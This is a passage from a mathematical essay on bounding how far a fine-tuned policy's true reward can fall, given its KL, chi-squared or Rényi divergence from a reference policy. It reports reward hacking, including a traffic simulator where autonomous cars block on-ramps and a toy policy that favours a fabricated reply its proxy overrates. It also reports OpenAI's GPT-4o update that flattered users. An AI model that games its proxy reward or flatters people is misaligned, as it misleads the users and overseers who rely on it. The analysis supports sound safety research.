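# Bounding a policy's true performance by its divergence from a trusted reference policy

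## Reference policies, likelihood ratios and measures of divergence

Developers of machine-learning systems often take a system whose performance they have measured and train it further, producing a new system whose performance they haven't measured. Results from statistics and reinforcement learning limit how much the performance can have changed. If the new system behaves much like the old one, its performance must be similar, and records of the old system still provide information about the new one. Both guarantees weaken as the systems' behaviour diverges, until they no longer rule out any outcome. How soon that happens depends a good deal on the measure of divergence.

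A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. The model answers a prompt by drawing one response from the distribution for that prompt. The reference policy, π₀, is the trusted or well-measured starting point. The trained policy, π, is its successor, usually produced by optimizing the reference for a higher score.

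True reward is what the designers care about, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a reply helped the person who asked. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls it an idealization. In practice, researchers approximate it with imperfect instruments such as independently written tests or expert review, and Wahi advises them to state what the instrument measures and not treat it as an oracle.

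### Why only one of the two policies has a record

A deployed model has a history of use, complaints and audits that its successor lacks before release, and testing only partly makes up for this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that did well on offline evaluations. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. In wide use, it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Within days OpenAI went back to the previous version, whose behaviour it already knew.

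By 2026 OpenAI was replaying past conversations with each candidate model before release and counting the unwanted replies. In its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5, and tail errors were roughly ten times larger. The method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. So even a developer with full access to the new model and a great deal of traffic to replay has only estimates, which are weakest for rare events.

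The reference is not always well documented either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers optimize a language model against scores from a second model fitted to human preferences. The reference is typically the checkpoint from an earlier supervised fine-tuning stage, as *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes. That checkpoint may never have been deployed to users. The mathematics is the same, but a limit on how far performance has dropped from the reference is of little use if the reference's own performance is unknown.

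### Three questions

Suppose a prompt allows only three replies: a vague one, a correct one and a confident fabrication. Training optimizes a proxy reward, which is a measurable stand-in for the true reward. In this example, the proxy's only flaw is that it overrates the fabrication.

| Reply | Reference probability | Trained probability | Likelihood ratio | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
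| Vague | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Fabricated | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 0 | 2 |

The likelihood ratio of an output y, also called its importance weight, is the trained policy's probability divided by the reference policy's:

w(y) = π(y) / π₀(y)

Everything that follows is some way of summarizing this one column of numbers.

In the toy case, true reward rose from 0.09 to 0.30 because the correct reply happened to gain probability. If the vague reply had been the valuable one, true reward would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.50. Someone who knows the two lists of probabilities, but not which replies are good, cannot rule out such a drop. A bound on how far true reward can fall is therefore a worst case over all the reward functions that might be the true one, and it needs no proxy.

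How accurately can data from the reference estimate the trained policy's true reward? This is the problem of off-policy evaluation, which Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe as estimating the value of a "target" policy from data that a different "logging" policy collected. Firms use it to screen candidate recommendation systems before live tests, and it matters most in fields like medicine and advertising, where live experiments can be costly or unethical. The basic method, importance sampling, multiplies each recorded reward by the likelihood ratio of its output and averages over the n records:

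estimate = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) r(yᵢ)

This estimate is right on average, because weighting by π/π₀ replaces the reference's probabilities with the trained policy's. A thousand reference replies would contain about 90 correct ones, each with weight 3.33, giving an estimate of 0.30. Fabrications are harder to estimate because they make up one in five of the trained policy's replies but only about ten of the thousand records, so each has a weight of 20. A sample of a hundred records has a better than one-in-three chance of containing none. Statisticians would say that the reference has poor coverage of fabrications, where coverage means how much probability the reference gives to the outputs that the trained policy favours. Coverage can greatly affect accuracy. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a logging policy that concentrated on promising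 items were as informative about the target policy as 100,000 records from one that chose uniformly at random.

With a language model, one can also generate new replies to old prompts, as OpenAI does, instead of reweighting. A person or another model must then judge the new replies. When the true reward depends on later events in the world, such as whether a patient recovers, the outcome needed to judge them does not exist yet.

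A proxy that is accurate on the reference policy can track true reward poorly on the trained policy. Under the toy reference, the proxy averages 0.11 against a true reward of 0.09, and their correlation is about 0.8, which most people would accept as decent. Under the trained policy, the proxy averages 0.70 against a true reward of 0.30, and the correlation drops to 0.25. The proxy is unchanged, but the fabricated reply, which it scores incorrectly, is twenty times as common under the trained policy.

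*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly like a human. Optimizing average speed led the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic ran fast while the cars on the ramps stood still. By this definition, the toy policy is not yet hacking, since its true reward went up.

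### Four ways to measure the distance

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV = ½ Σ |π(y) − π₀(y)|

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has moved from one place to another, and it lies between 0 and 1. In the toy case, 0.40 left the vague reply, so TV is 0.40. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that TV also determines how often the best possible guesser errs when trying to tell which of two distributions produced a sample. If the two are equally likely beforehand, a TV of 0.40 means the guesser is wrong 30% of the time. Some authors leave out the factor ½, which would make the figure 0.80, so combining formulas from different papers requires checking which definition each uses.

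KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken over the trained policy's outputs:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln w(y) = E_π[ln w]

where E_π stands for an average over outputs drawn from π. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The toy value is 0.67 nats. Estimating it for real models is easy, which explains much of its popularity. One samples replies from the trained policy, adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens (word fragments) under each model, subtracts, and averages. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on post-training, remarks that practitioners watch this number during training, and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

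Total variation is symmetric, but KL is not. Averaging over the reference's outputs gives KL(π₀‖π), which is 0.39 nats in the toy case. Names for the two directions vary. Lambert calls the average over the trained policy's outputs "reverse KL", while Wahi calls it "forward KL". It is safer to specify which policy's outputs are averaged over. From here on, "KL divergence" alone means KL(π‖π₀), the average over the trained policy's outputs.

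Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the likelihood ratio under the reference policy. The ratio's mean under the reference is always 1, so

χ² = E_π₀[(w − 1)²] = E_π[w] − 1

and the toy value is 4.28. The second form is the handier one: one plus chi-squared is the likelihood ratio averaged over the trained policy's own outputs. Huang and colleagues use exactly that average as their measure of coverage, with a comparison policy in the role of π.

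Rényi divergence is a family with an adjustable order α. For positive orders other than 1, van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the definition

D_α(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_π[w^(α−1)]

Limits define the Rényi divergence at the remaining orders, including 1 and infinity. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and order infinity is the log of the largest likelihood ratio. Here the three values are 0.67, 1.66 and 3.00.

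KL, chi-squared and every Rényi divergence of order 1 or above are infinite if the trained policy can produce an output to which the reference gives probability zero. Total variation is always finite, and Rényi divergences of order below 1 are finite as long as the two policies have some output in common. The swapped KL, KL(π₀‖π), is infinite if the reference can produce an output that the trained policy cannot. Language models mostly avoid these zero probabilities. As Wahi points out, a model that applies a softmax to finite scores, with no hard exclusions at sampling time, gives every allowed finite sequence positive probability. The likelihood ratios are then finite, though they can be extremely large.

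### Why the measures come in a fixed order

The values 0.67, 1.66 and 3.00 increase, and they always do. The reason is visible once the logarithm is gone:

exp(D_α) = (E_π[w^(α−1)])^(1/(α−1))

The right-hand side is a power mean of the likelihood ratio over the trained policy's outputs. At order 1 it is the geometric mean (1.95 in the toy case), at order 2 the ordinary mean (5.28), and at order infinity the maximum (20). A power mean never falls as its exponent rises. For exponents 0 < s < t, the function x^(t/s) is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so E_π[w^t] ≥ (E_π[w^s])^(t/s). Taking the t-th root of both sides gives (E_π[w^t])^(1/t) ≥ (E_π[w^s])^(1/s). Van Erven and Harremoës prove the result for all orders from zero to infinity.

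The most useful special case takes one line. The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality runs the other way:

KL = E_π[ln w] ≤ ln E_π[w] = ln(1 + χ²)

*On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (Nishiyama and Sason, 2020) shows that a limit on chi-squared divergence also limits KL divergence, because Rényi divergence rises with its order. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the reverse does not hold, using a distribution with exponential tails and a standard normal for which KL is finite but every Rényi divergence of order above 1 is infinite.

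The divergence is the same at every order only when the likelihood ratio is the same for everything the trained policy produces (setting aside cases where the divergence is infinite). For example, suppose a developer filters the reference by discarding replies that make up half of its probability, then renormalizes. Every surviving reply has a ratio of exactly 2, and the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, at every order. The toy policy has nearly the same KL, 0.67, but its largest ratio is 20. KL alone barely distinguishes these two policies, though anyone reweighting old records would much prefer the filter.

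When a trained policy stays close to the reference, the choice of divergence measure hardly matters. Nishiyama and Sason show that as the largest likelihood ratio approaches 1, ln(1 + χ²) approaches twice the KL divergence, so each approximately determines the other. This relation fails when the trained policy gives substantial probability to actions the reference almost never took.

### What a single rare output does

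The fabricated reply accounts for most of the larger divergences in the toy case. One plus chi-squared is the sum of π²/π₀ over the replies, to which the vague reply contributes 0.28, the correct one 1.00 and the fabricated one 4.00. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the log of that sum, and the order-infinity divergence is the log of the fabricated reply's ratio π/π₀ alone. The measures respond differently if the fabrication becomes ten times rarer under the reference, with the spare probability going to the correct reply and the trained policy staying at (0.50, 0.30, 0.20).

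| Measure | Reference (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | Reference (0.90, 0.099, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| KL averaged over reference outputs | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| KL averaged over trained outputs | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.66 | 3.72 |
| Rényi, order infinity | 3.00 | 5.30 |
| Chi-squared | 4.28 | 40.2 |

Total variation does not change, and the KL that averages over reference outputs barely changes, but chi-squared rises more than ninefold. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the contrast in terms of the log ratio, whose growth KL penalizes linearly and chi-squared exponentially. The extra sensitivity is realistic for importance sampling, where a record with a weight of 200 can ruin an estimate. It looks excessive for a worst-case fall in a reward between 0 and 1, since the same amount of probability has moved in both columns.

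### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

The standard way to keep a language model near its reference is to charge it for the distance. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

maximize E_π[r̂(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r̂ is the proxy reward and the coefficient β sets the price of a nat. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever output scores highest, which in the toy case means fabricating every time. With it, the exact optimum is

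π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. Solve this formula for r̂, substitute the result into the objective, and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_β.

So the optimum is the reference with each output reweighted by exp(r̂/β), and its likelihood ratio depends only on the output's proxy score. The toy trained policy is such an optimum. With β at 0.56, the three replies get multipliers of 1, 6 and 36, and reweighting (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) by these gives exactly (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Halving β squares the multipliers. The fabrication then gets 76% of the probability, KL rises from 0.67 to 3.27 nats, and true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.19 while the proxy rises from 0.70 to 1.71. Halving β again lowers true reward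 to 0.007, far below the reference's 0.09, which does count as hacking. β alone does not determine how far the policy moves from the reference, because that distance also depends on the proxy's scores and the reference's probabilities.

Real training only approximates this optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Many developers have also stopped using the penalty. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty toward a reference, partly because dropping it speeds up improvement and partly because drift from the model that generates the training samples had become the more pressing problem. The formula for the optimum does not apply to those models, but developers can still measure their divergence from the starting checkpoint. Lambert shows a healthy run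 with β at zero in which KL rises and then fluctuates.

### What proofs, logged data and training runs can establish

A proof covers every pair of policies and every reward function that meets its assumptions, including failures nobody has thought of. But a worst-case bound is pessimistic and gives little information about what will actually happen. Wahi argues that distance alone cannot rank methods by how vulnerable they are, since a policy can move far from the reference into regions where the evaluator is accurate, or move only slightly and find an exploit. Relabelling the toy replies so that the rare one is correct leaves every divergence unchanged but increases true reward twentyfold.

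Tests on logged data can show how large an estimator's errors are in practice. A researcher estimates a policy's value from another policy's records and compares the estimate with a value obtained some other way, ideally by running the policy. The result holds for that domain and for roughly that amount of divergence between the two policies. It provides no assurance about outputs that the records do not contain.

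Unlike proofs or old records, training experiments show which policies optimization actually produces. Their weakness is that measuring true reward properly at every step would take far too much human judgment. In their language-model experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues follow the common practice of using a large reward model to stand in for true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In their other environments they trained a policy directly on the true reward, but they did not do this with the large model because they found that it could also be hacked under enough optimization pressure.

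## Proofs of how far true reward can fall at a given divergence

Every proof that uses a divergence to limit the fall in true reward also assumes something about how true reward is distributed under the reference policy. Weaker assumptions require a stricter divergence.

These proofs cover a single decision, meaning one draw from each policy, such as one complete reply to a prompt. J₀ is the reference policy's expected true reward, and J is the trained policy's. It is sometimes easier to work with a nonnegative loss ℓ, such as the gap between the reward and its maximum. With this choice, a fall in expected reward is an equal rise in expected loss. Statisticians call these bounds change-of-measure inequalities because they use an average under one distribution to bound the average under another.

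### Reward between 0 and 1

If true reward lies between 0 and 1, total variation limits the fall directly:

J₀ − J = Σ (π₀(y) − π(y)) r(y) ≤ TV

The sum is largest, and equals TV, when r is 1 on every output that lost probability and 0 on the rest. That reward function could be the true one, so studying the two policies more closely cannot improve the bound. In the toy case of the previous section, it gives 1 to the vague reply and 0 to everything else.

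Total variation is also no harder to estimate than KL. It equals the average of max(0, 1 − 1/w) over the trained policy's outputs, which uses the same log-probabilities. But developers usually log KL and set their limits in nats, so the conversion matters. The best-known one is Pinsker's inequality:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

For the toy policy, at 0.67 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows true reward to fall by up to 0.58. At 2 nats it allows a fall of 1, the whole range of the reward, so from there on the bound is vacuous. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) points out that any two distributions with finite KL divergence must overlap, but Pinsker's inequality cannot establish this for two distributions 2.01 nats apart.

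The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality repairs this:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

One of Canonne's proofs starts from the facts that Σ min(π, π₀) = 1 − TV and Σ max(π, π₀) = 1 + TV, where the sums run over all outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums is at least (Σ √(π π₀))². That square equals (E_π[w^(−1/2)])², where w = π/π₀, and by Jensen's inequality it is at least exp(−E_π[ln w]) = e^(−KL). So 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which rearranges to TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

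The new bound is 0.93 at 2 nats and 0.997 at 5 nats. It never reaches 1, but for small divergences it is looser than Pinsker's by a factor of up to √2. *On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossing point at 1.594 nats. *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020) derives the tightest possible conversion from KL to total variation as a one-dimensional minimization, which gives 0.865 at 2 nats. An ordinary filter almost reaches this limit. Keeping only a fraction e^(−2) of the reference's probability, about 13.5%, gives a divergence of exactly 2 nats and moves the other 86.5% onto the outputs it keeps. If the filter discarded everything of value, reward would fall by that much.

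Neither inequality uses the reference's average true reward, so both give looser guarantees than they could. Suppose that average is 0.90. Subtracting the Pinsker bound from it leaves a guarantee that reaches zero at 1.62 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber guarantee reaches zero only slightly later, at 1.66 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound on total variation is never vacuous, but the guarantee it gives for a particular system's reward can be.

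A sharper argument turns each output into a coin toss that succeeds with probability r(y). The chance of success is then J₀ under the reference and J under the trained policy. Processing outputs in this way cannot increase a divergence, a property called the data-processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for every Rényi order from zero to infinity. Therefore

kl(J, J₀) ≤ KL(π‖π₀), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

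*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to two outcomes to prove refined versions of both Pinsker's inequality and Bretagnolle–Huber. With J₀ at 0.90 and a divergence of 1 nat, the two-outcome reduction guarantees a reward of at least 0.31, compared with 0.19 from Pinsker and 0.10 from Bretagnolle–Huber. The guarantee reaches zero at ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the reference earns zero reward on a tenth of its outputs, a policy that produces only those failures has exactly that divergence, so no proof based on KL and J₀ alone can guarantee a positive reward there.

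### Unbounded reward with thin tails

Many rewards have no natural range. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, regards boundedness as unrealistic for reward models, most of which end in a linear layer that can output any number. The usual replacement is to assume that reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference, with parameter σ:

ln E_π₀[exp(λ(r − J₀))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ

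A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. The assumption roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under that distribution.

The proof needs the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which holds for any function f of the output:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln E_π₀[e^f]

To see why, multiply the reference's probabilities by e^f and renormalize. The KL divergence of π from the resulting policy works out to KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[f] + ln E_π₀[e^f], and no KL divergence is negative. Now let f be −λ(r − J₀) for some positive λ. The sub-Gaussian assumption bounds the last term, which leaves

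J₀ − J ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/σ, so

J₀ − J ≤ σ √(2 KL)

By Hoeffding's lemma, any reward between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = ½. Substituting that value gives √(KL/2), which is Pinsker's inequality again. Canonne derives Pinsker's inequality this way and also includes Hao-Chung Cheng's proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which uses the same formula with a different choice of function.

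A normally distributed reward can fall by the full amount the bound allows. Reweighting a normal distribution by e^(−λr) lowers its mean by λσ² and produces a divergence of λ²σ²/2 nats from the original. The mean can therefore fall by two standard deviations at a divergence of two nats, and by four at eight nats.

### The same inequality as a ceiling on improvement

The same proof works in both directions, so σ√(2KL) also limits how far reward can rise. Mroueh uses this limit to explain why, in earlier experiments, reward gains grew roughly with the square root of KL, both for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of n sampled replies. If reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference, no training algorithm can beat that rate. The limit is higher when reward has fatter tails under the reference. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails lie between Gaussian and exponential, Mroueh's limit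 is σ√(2KL) + c·KL, where c is the scale of the exponential part. The second term dominates when KL is large, which makes the limit close to linear in KL.

Rényi divergence can lower the ceiling when something is also known about the trained policy's tails. Suppose reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference and s under the trained policy. For any order α between 0 and 1, Mroueh proves that

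J − J₀ ≤ √( 2 [(1 − α)s² + ασ²] · D_α(π‖π₀)/α )

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary KL bound. As α approaches 0, it becomes s√(2 KL(π₀‖π)), which uses the KL divergence with its arguments swapped and the trained policy's spread s. The Rényi bound is tighter than the KL bound whenever D_α is less than ασ²/((1 − α)s² + ασ²) times the KL divergence.

The two ceilings can differ widely when training makes rewards more uniform. Suppose outputs are numbers, each equal to its own reward. They are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, and normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 after training. The KL divergence is 2.31 nats, so the usual ceiling on the gain is 2.15. The α → 0 version gives 1.39, much closer to the actual gain of 1. If the standard deviation had stayed at 1, every order would have given exactly 1, and the refinement would not have tightened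 the ceiling.

The refinement is awkward to use as a safety guarantee because it requires knowing the spread of true reward under a policy whose true reward nobody has measured. Mroueh acknowledges that the tails of the true reward are unknown even when those of the proxy are known. The refinement is more useful for explaining why measured gains fall short of the square-root curve. It also implies that limiting training by a divergence of order below 1 may lower the achievable reward, and Mroueh cites experiments with related divergences in which reward improved less than under a KL constraint.

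### Finite variance, or only a finite mean

Sub-Gaussian tails are a strong assumption for losses such as financial damage, where a few events account for much of the total. Finite variance is far weaker. Since w averages to 1 under the reference,

J₀ − J = −E_π₀[(w − 1)(r − J₀)] ≤ √χ² · SD₀(r)

where SD₀(r) is the standard deviation of true reward under the reference. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and it is an equality when reward declines linearly with the likelihood ratio. For any pair of policies, then, there is a reward function that falls by the full amount.

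Under the weaker assumption, the bound grows faster with divergence. It is √(e^(D₂) − 1) standard deviations, where D₂ is the order-2 divergence, which gives 1.31 at 1 nat, 12.1 at 5 nats and 148 at 10 nats. The sub-Gaussian bound at the same values of KL is 1.41, 3.16 and 4.47. D₂ is never smaller than KL, so for a given policy the D₂ bound can be even looser than this comparison suggests.

For a reward between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most ½, so the fall is at most ½√χ². Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, lists the equivalent inequality for total variation. The chi-squared bound is vacuous once χ² reaches 4. The toy policy's χ² is 4.28, but Pinsker's inequality still limits its fall to 0.58. Replacing ½ with a measured standard deviation can tighten the chi-squared bound. If only the vague reply has value, the reward's standard deviation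 under the reference is 0.3, and the bound drops to 0.62.

With a ratio cap, even the variance can be infinite. If no likelihood ratio exceeds M, then

E_π[ℓ] = E_π₀[w ℓ] ≤ M · E_π₀[ℓ]

The loss must not be negative, because otherwise a policy could raise the total by dropping outputs with negative losses. Say a reference system causes $1,000 of damage a day on average, nearly all of it from one disaster every few decades. A successor with a ratio cap of 2 causes at most $2,000 a day on average. The argument works even if no one knows what the disaster is. It requires the correct long-run average, which a few years of records without a disaster will badly underestimate.

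### Hölder's inequality and the matching order

The last two arguments belong to one family. Hölder's inequality splits an average of a product into two factors, and applying it to wℓ gives

E_π[ℓ] = E_π₀[w ℓ] ≤ (E_π₀[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_π₀[ℓ^p])^(1/p), where 1/α + 1/p = 1

Solving the last equation gives α = p/(p − 1). The definition of Rényi divergence makes E_π₀[w^α] equal to exp((α − 1)D_α), and (α − 1)/α is 1/p, so the first factor is exp(D_α/p). The second is the p-norm of the loss, written ‖ℓ‖_p. The result is

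E_π[ℓ] ≤ ‖ℓ‖_p · exp(D_α/p)

The choice of p depends on how heavy the tail is. A thinner tail keeps higher moments finite, which allows a larger p. A larger p means a lower order α, and the divergence never increases as its order falls. At p = 2 the inequality is a version of the variance bound that uses the root mean square of the loss instead of its standard deviation. At p = 1 the order is infinite and the inequality is the ratio cap.

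| Assumption about loss under the reference | Rényi order | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and B | 1 (KL) | expected loss rises by at most B√(KL/2) |
| Sub-Gaussian with parameter σ | 1 (KL) | rises by at most σ√(2KL) |
| Sub-gamma with parameters σ and c | 1 (KL) | rises by at most σ√(2KL) + c·KL |
| Finite fourth moment | 4/3 | expected loss is at most ‖ℓ‖₄ · exp(D/4) |
| Finite variance | 2 | rises by at most SD₀(ℓ) · √(e^D − 1) |
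| Finite moment of order 1.5 | 3 | expected loss is at most ‖ℓ‖₁.₅ · exp(2D/3) |
| Finite mean only | infinity | expected loss is at most E_π₀[ℓ] · e^D |

Applied mathematicians developed these bounds for quantities governed by rare events, in work such as *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013). *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) extends them to any non-negative quantity and minimizes over p, which helps when the divergence is known at several orders. Its formulas look different because it divides the usual Rényi divergence by the order. The same inequality is also used outside the study of policies. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a short proof and credits the inequality to Bégin and colleagues, and *Novel Change of Measure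 Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) collects counterparts for other divergences.

Unlike the variance bound, the general form can be loose even when the two policies are identical. The divergence is then zero and the limit is ‖ℓ‖_p, which can be much larger than the true expected loss. For a failure with loss 1 that happens once in 10,000 outputs, the 2-norm is 0.01, a hundred times the expected loss. The bounds on the rise in loss correctly give zero when the policies are identical.

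Birrell and colleagues also identify the policy for which the inequality is exact. For a given loss and p, it is the reference with each output reweighted in proportion to ℓ^(p−1). Under a KL limit, the worst policy instead reweights each output in proportion to e^(λℓ). The optimum of KL-regularized fine-tuning has the same form, with the proxy reward in place of the loss. So the worst case for a given KL is a policy that ordinary fine-tuning would produce if its proxy ranked outputs exactly backwards. Real proxies are rarely that bad overall, but they can be over the small set of outputs the trained policy favors.

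### Why KL requires exponential moments

Letting p grow without limit lowers the matching order to 1, the KL case, but makes the bound trivial. The factor exp(D/p) tends to 1 and the p-norm tends to the largest possible loss, so the bound reduces to the fact that an average cannot exceed the maximum. Useful KL bounds come instead from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which requires E_π₀[e^(λℓ)] to be finite for some positive λ. This condition is much stronger than having finite moments of every order. For example, a log-normal loss has finite moments of every order, but E_π₀[e^(λℓ)] is infinite for every positive λ.

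Without the exponential moment, no bound based on KL exists. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target, some policy with arbitrarily small KL divergence raises the quantity's average above that target. They apply the theorem to errors in a proxy reward, but it also holds for a true loss. For a large threshold t, the policy gives outputs with a loss above t a total probability of c/t. Those outputs contribute at least c to expected loss, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

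A loss that exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for every t above 1 has a mean of 1.5 and finite variance. Raising the probability of a loss above 10,000 from 10^(−12) to 10^(−3), while keeping the conditional distributions above and below that threshold fixed, adds at least 10 to the expected loss. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats, which would be too small to notice on most training dashboards, while the order-2 Rényi divergence is 13.8 nats.

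Whether a real loss has thin tails is hard to check. Birrell and colleagues give the example of 124 recorded lifetimes of lithium-ion batteries, very few of which lie in the tails that determine the risk of early failure. For a deployed model, a failure that happens once in 10,000 replies has a 37% chance of not appearing in an audit of 10,000 replies. Such a sample can support an estimate of the variance of ordinary rewards, but thin tails beyond it remain an assumption. A reward that is capped by design, such as the result of a pass-or-fail test, doesn't require this assumption.

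### A failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs

Suppose the reference produces some disastrous output with probability q = 0.0001. How common can it become after training?

Merging outputs cannot increase the divergence, by the data-processing inequality, so we only need to track two outcomes, failure and everything else. The worst policy raises the probability of failure to p and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs by the same factor, so merging leaves the divergence unchanged. Setting the two-outcome divergence equal to D, the allowed number of nats, then gives the limit on p.

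Under KL, the equation is kl(p, q) = D. It has no closed-form solution, but for D = 1 a numerical search gives p = 0.1555:

0.1555 × ln(1,555) + 0.8445 × ln(0.8445/0.9999) = 1.143 − 0.143 = 1.000

At order 2, one plus chi-squared equals e^D, and the chi-squared divergence between two such coins is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Hence

p = q + √((e^D − 1) q(1 − q))

which for D = 1 is 0.0001 + 1.311 × 0.0100 = 0.0132. At order infinity the failure can become at most e^D times as likely, so p = q e^D = 0.00027.

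| Limit on the divergence | KL | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 2.3% | 0.33% | 0.011% |
| 1 nat | 15.5% | 1.3% | 0.027% |
| 2 nats | 28.2% | 2.5% | 0.074% |
| 5 nats | 61.5% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 10 nats | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

KL allows such a large increase in failures because the log of that increase counts only on the outputs where the policy fails. Making failure 1,555 times as likely adds 7.35 nats on each failing output, but only 15.5% of outputs fail. The log ratio is slightly negative on the rest, so the average is 1 nat. Pinsker's bound, which ignores how rare failure was under the reference policy, would allow a failure rate of 71%.

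All three columns become vacuous at the same distance, ln 10,000 or 9.21 nats, because a policy that always fails in this way is a filtered reference, and a filter's divergence is the same at every order. The event form of Hölder's inequality leads to the same threshold. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026), a paper on getting identical devices to choose different roles, proves that form for every order above 1, including infinity. In the present notation it is

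π(A) ≤ (π₀(A) · e^(D_α))^((α−1)/α)

and the right-hand side reaches 1 exactly when D_α reaches −ln π₀(A).

A developer can't tighten a guarantee just by switching to a higher order, because the table's columns cover different sets of policies. A limit of 1 nat at order infinity is much stricter than a limit of 1 nat of KL. The policy that fails 15.5% of the time has a KL divergence of 1 nat, but its order-2 divergence is 5.49 nats and its order-infinity divergence is 7.35 nats. Each of these three values gives the same 15.5% limit on the failure rate.

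For most policies the limits differ, and the best order depends on how rare the event is. The toy policy's divergences are 0.67, 1.66 and 3.00, and they give these limits for two of its events:

| Event | Under the reference | Actual, after training | KL limit | Order-2 limit | Order-infinity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reply | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Any reply but the vague one | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.72 | vacuous |

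Birrell and colleagues find the same crossover in their plots, with KL bounds tighter for typical events and Rényi bounds tighter once an event is rare enough. They suggest computing both and using the smaller, since the second takes little extra computation. For a language model, higher-order Rényi divergences may take more computation to estimate, because they depend on the largest likelihood ratios, which a modest sample can miss.

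### What a vacuous bound leaves open

Because these limits are worst cases, a vacuous bound means only that some true reward satisfying the assumption would be as low as possible after training. It is not evidence that the actual true reward would be that low.

If the reference solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a trained policy that gives only the reference's correct solutions is about the best result training could have. Its divergence from the reference is 9.21 nats at every order. The policy that always produces the disastrous output has the same divergence, so telling the two apart requires checking their answers.

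Because of the symmetry, a strict divergence limit restricts gains as well as losses. The calculation for the rare failure also applies to the rare success, so a limit of 1 nat at order infinity keeps the probability of each below 0.03%. A limit of 1 nat of KL would allow either rate to reach 15.5%.

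## Proofs for long outputs and many-step tasks

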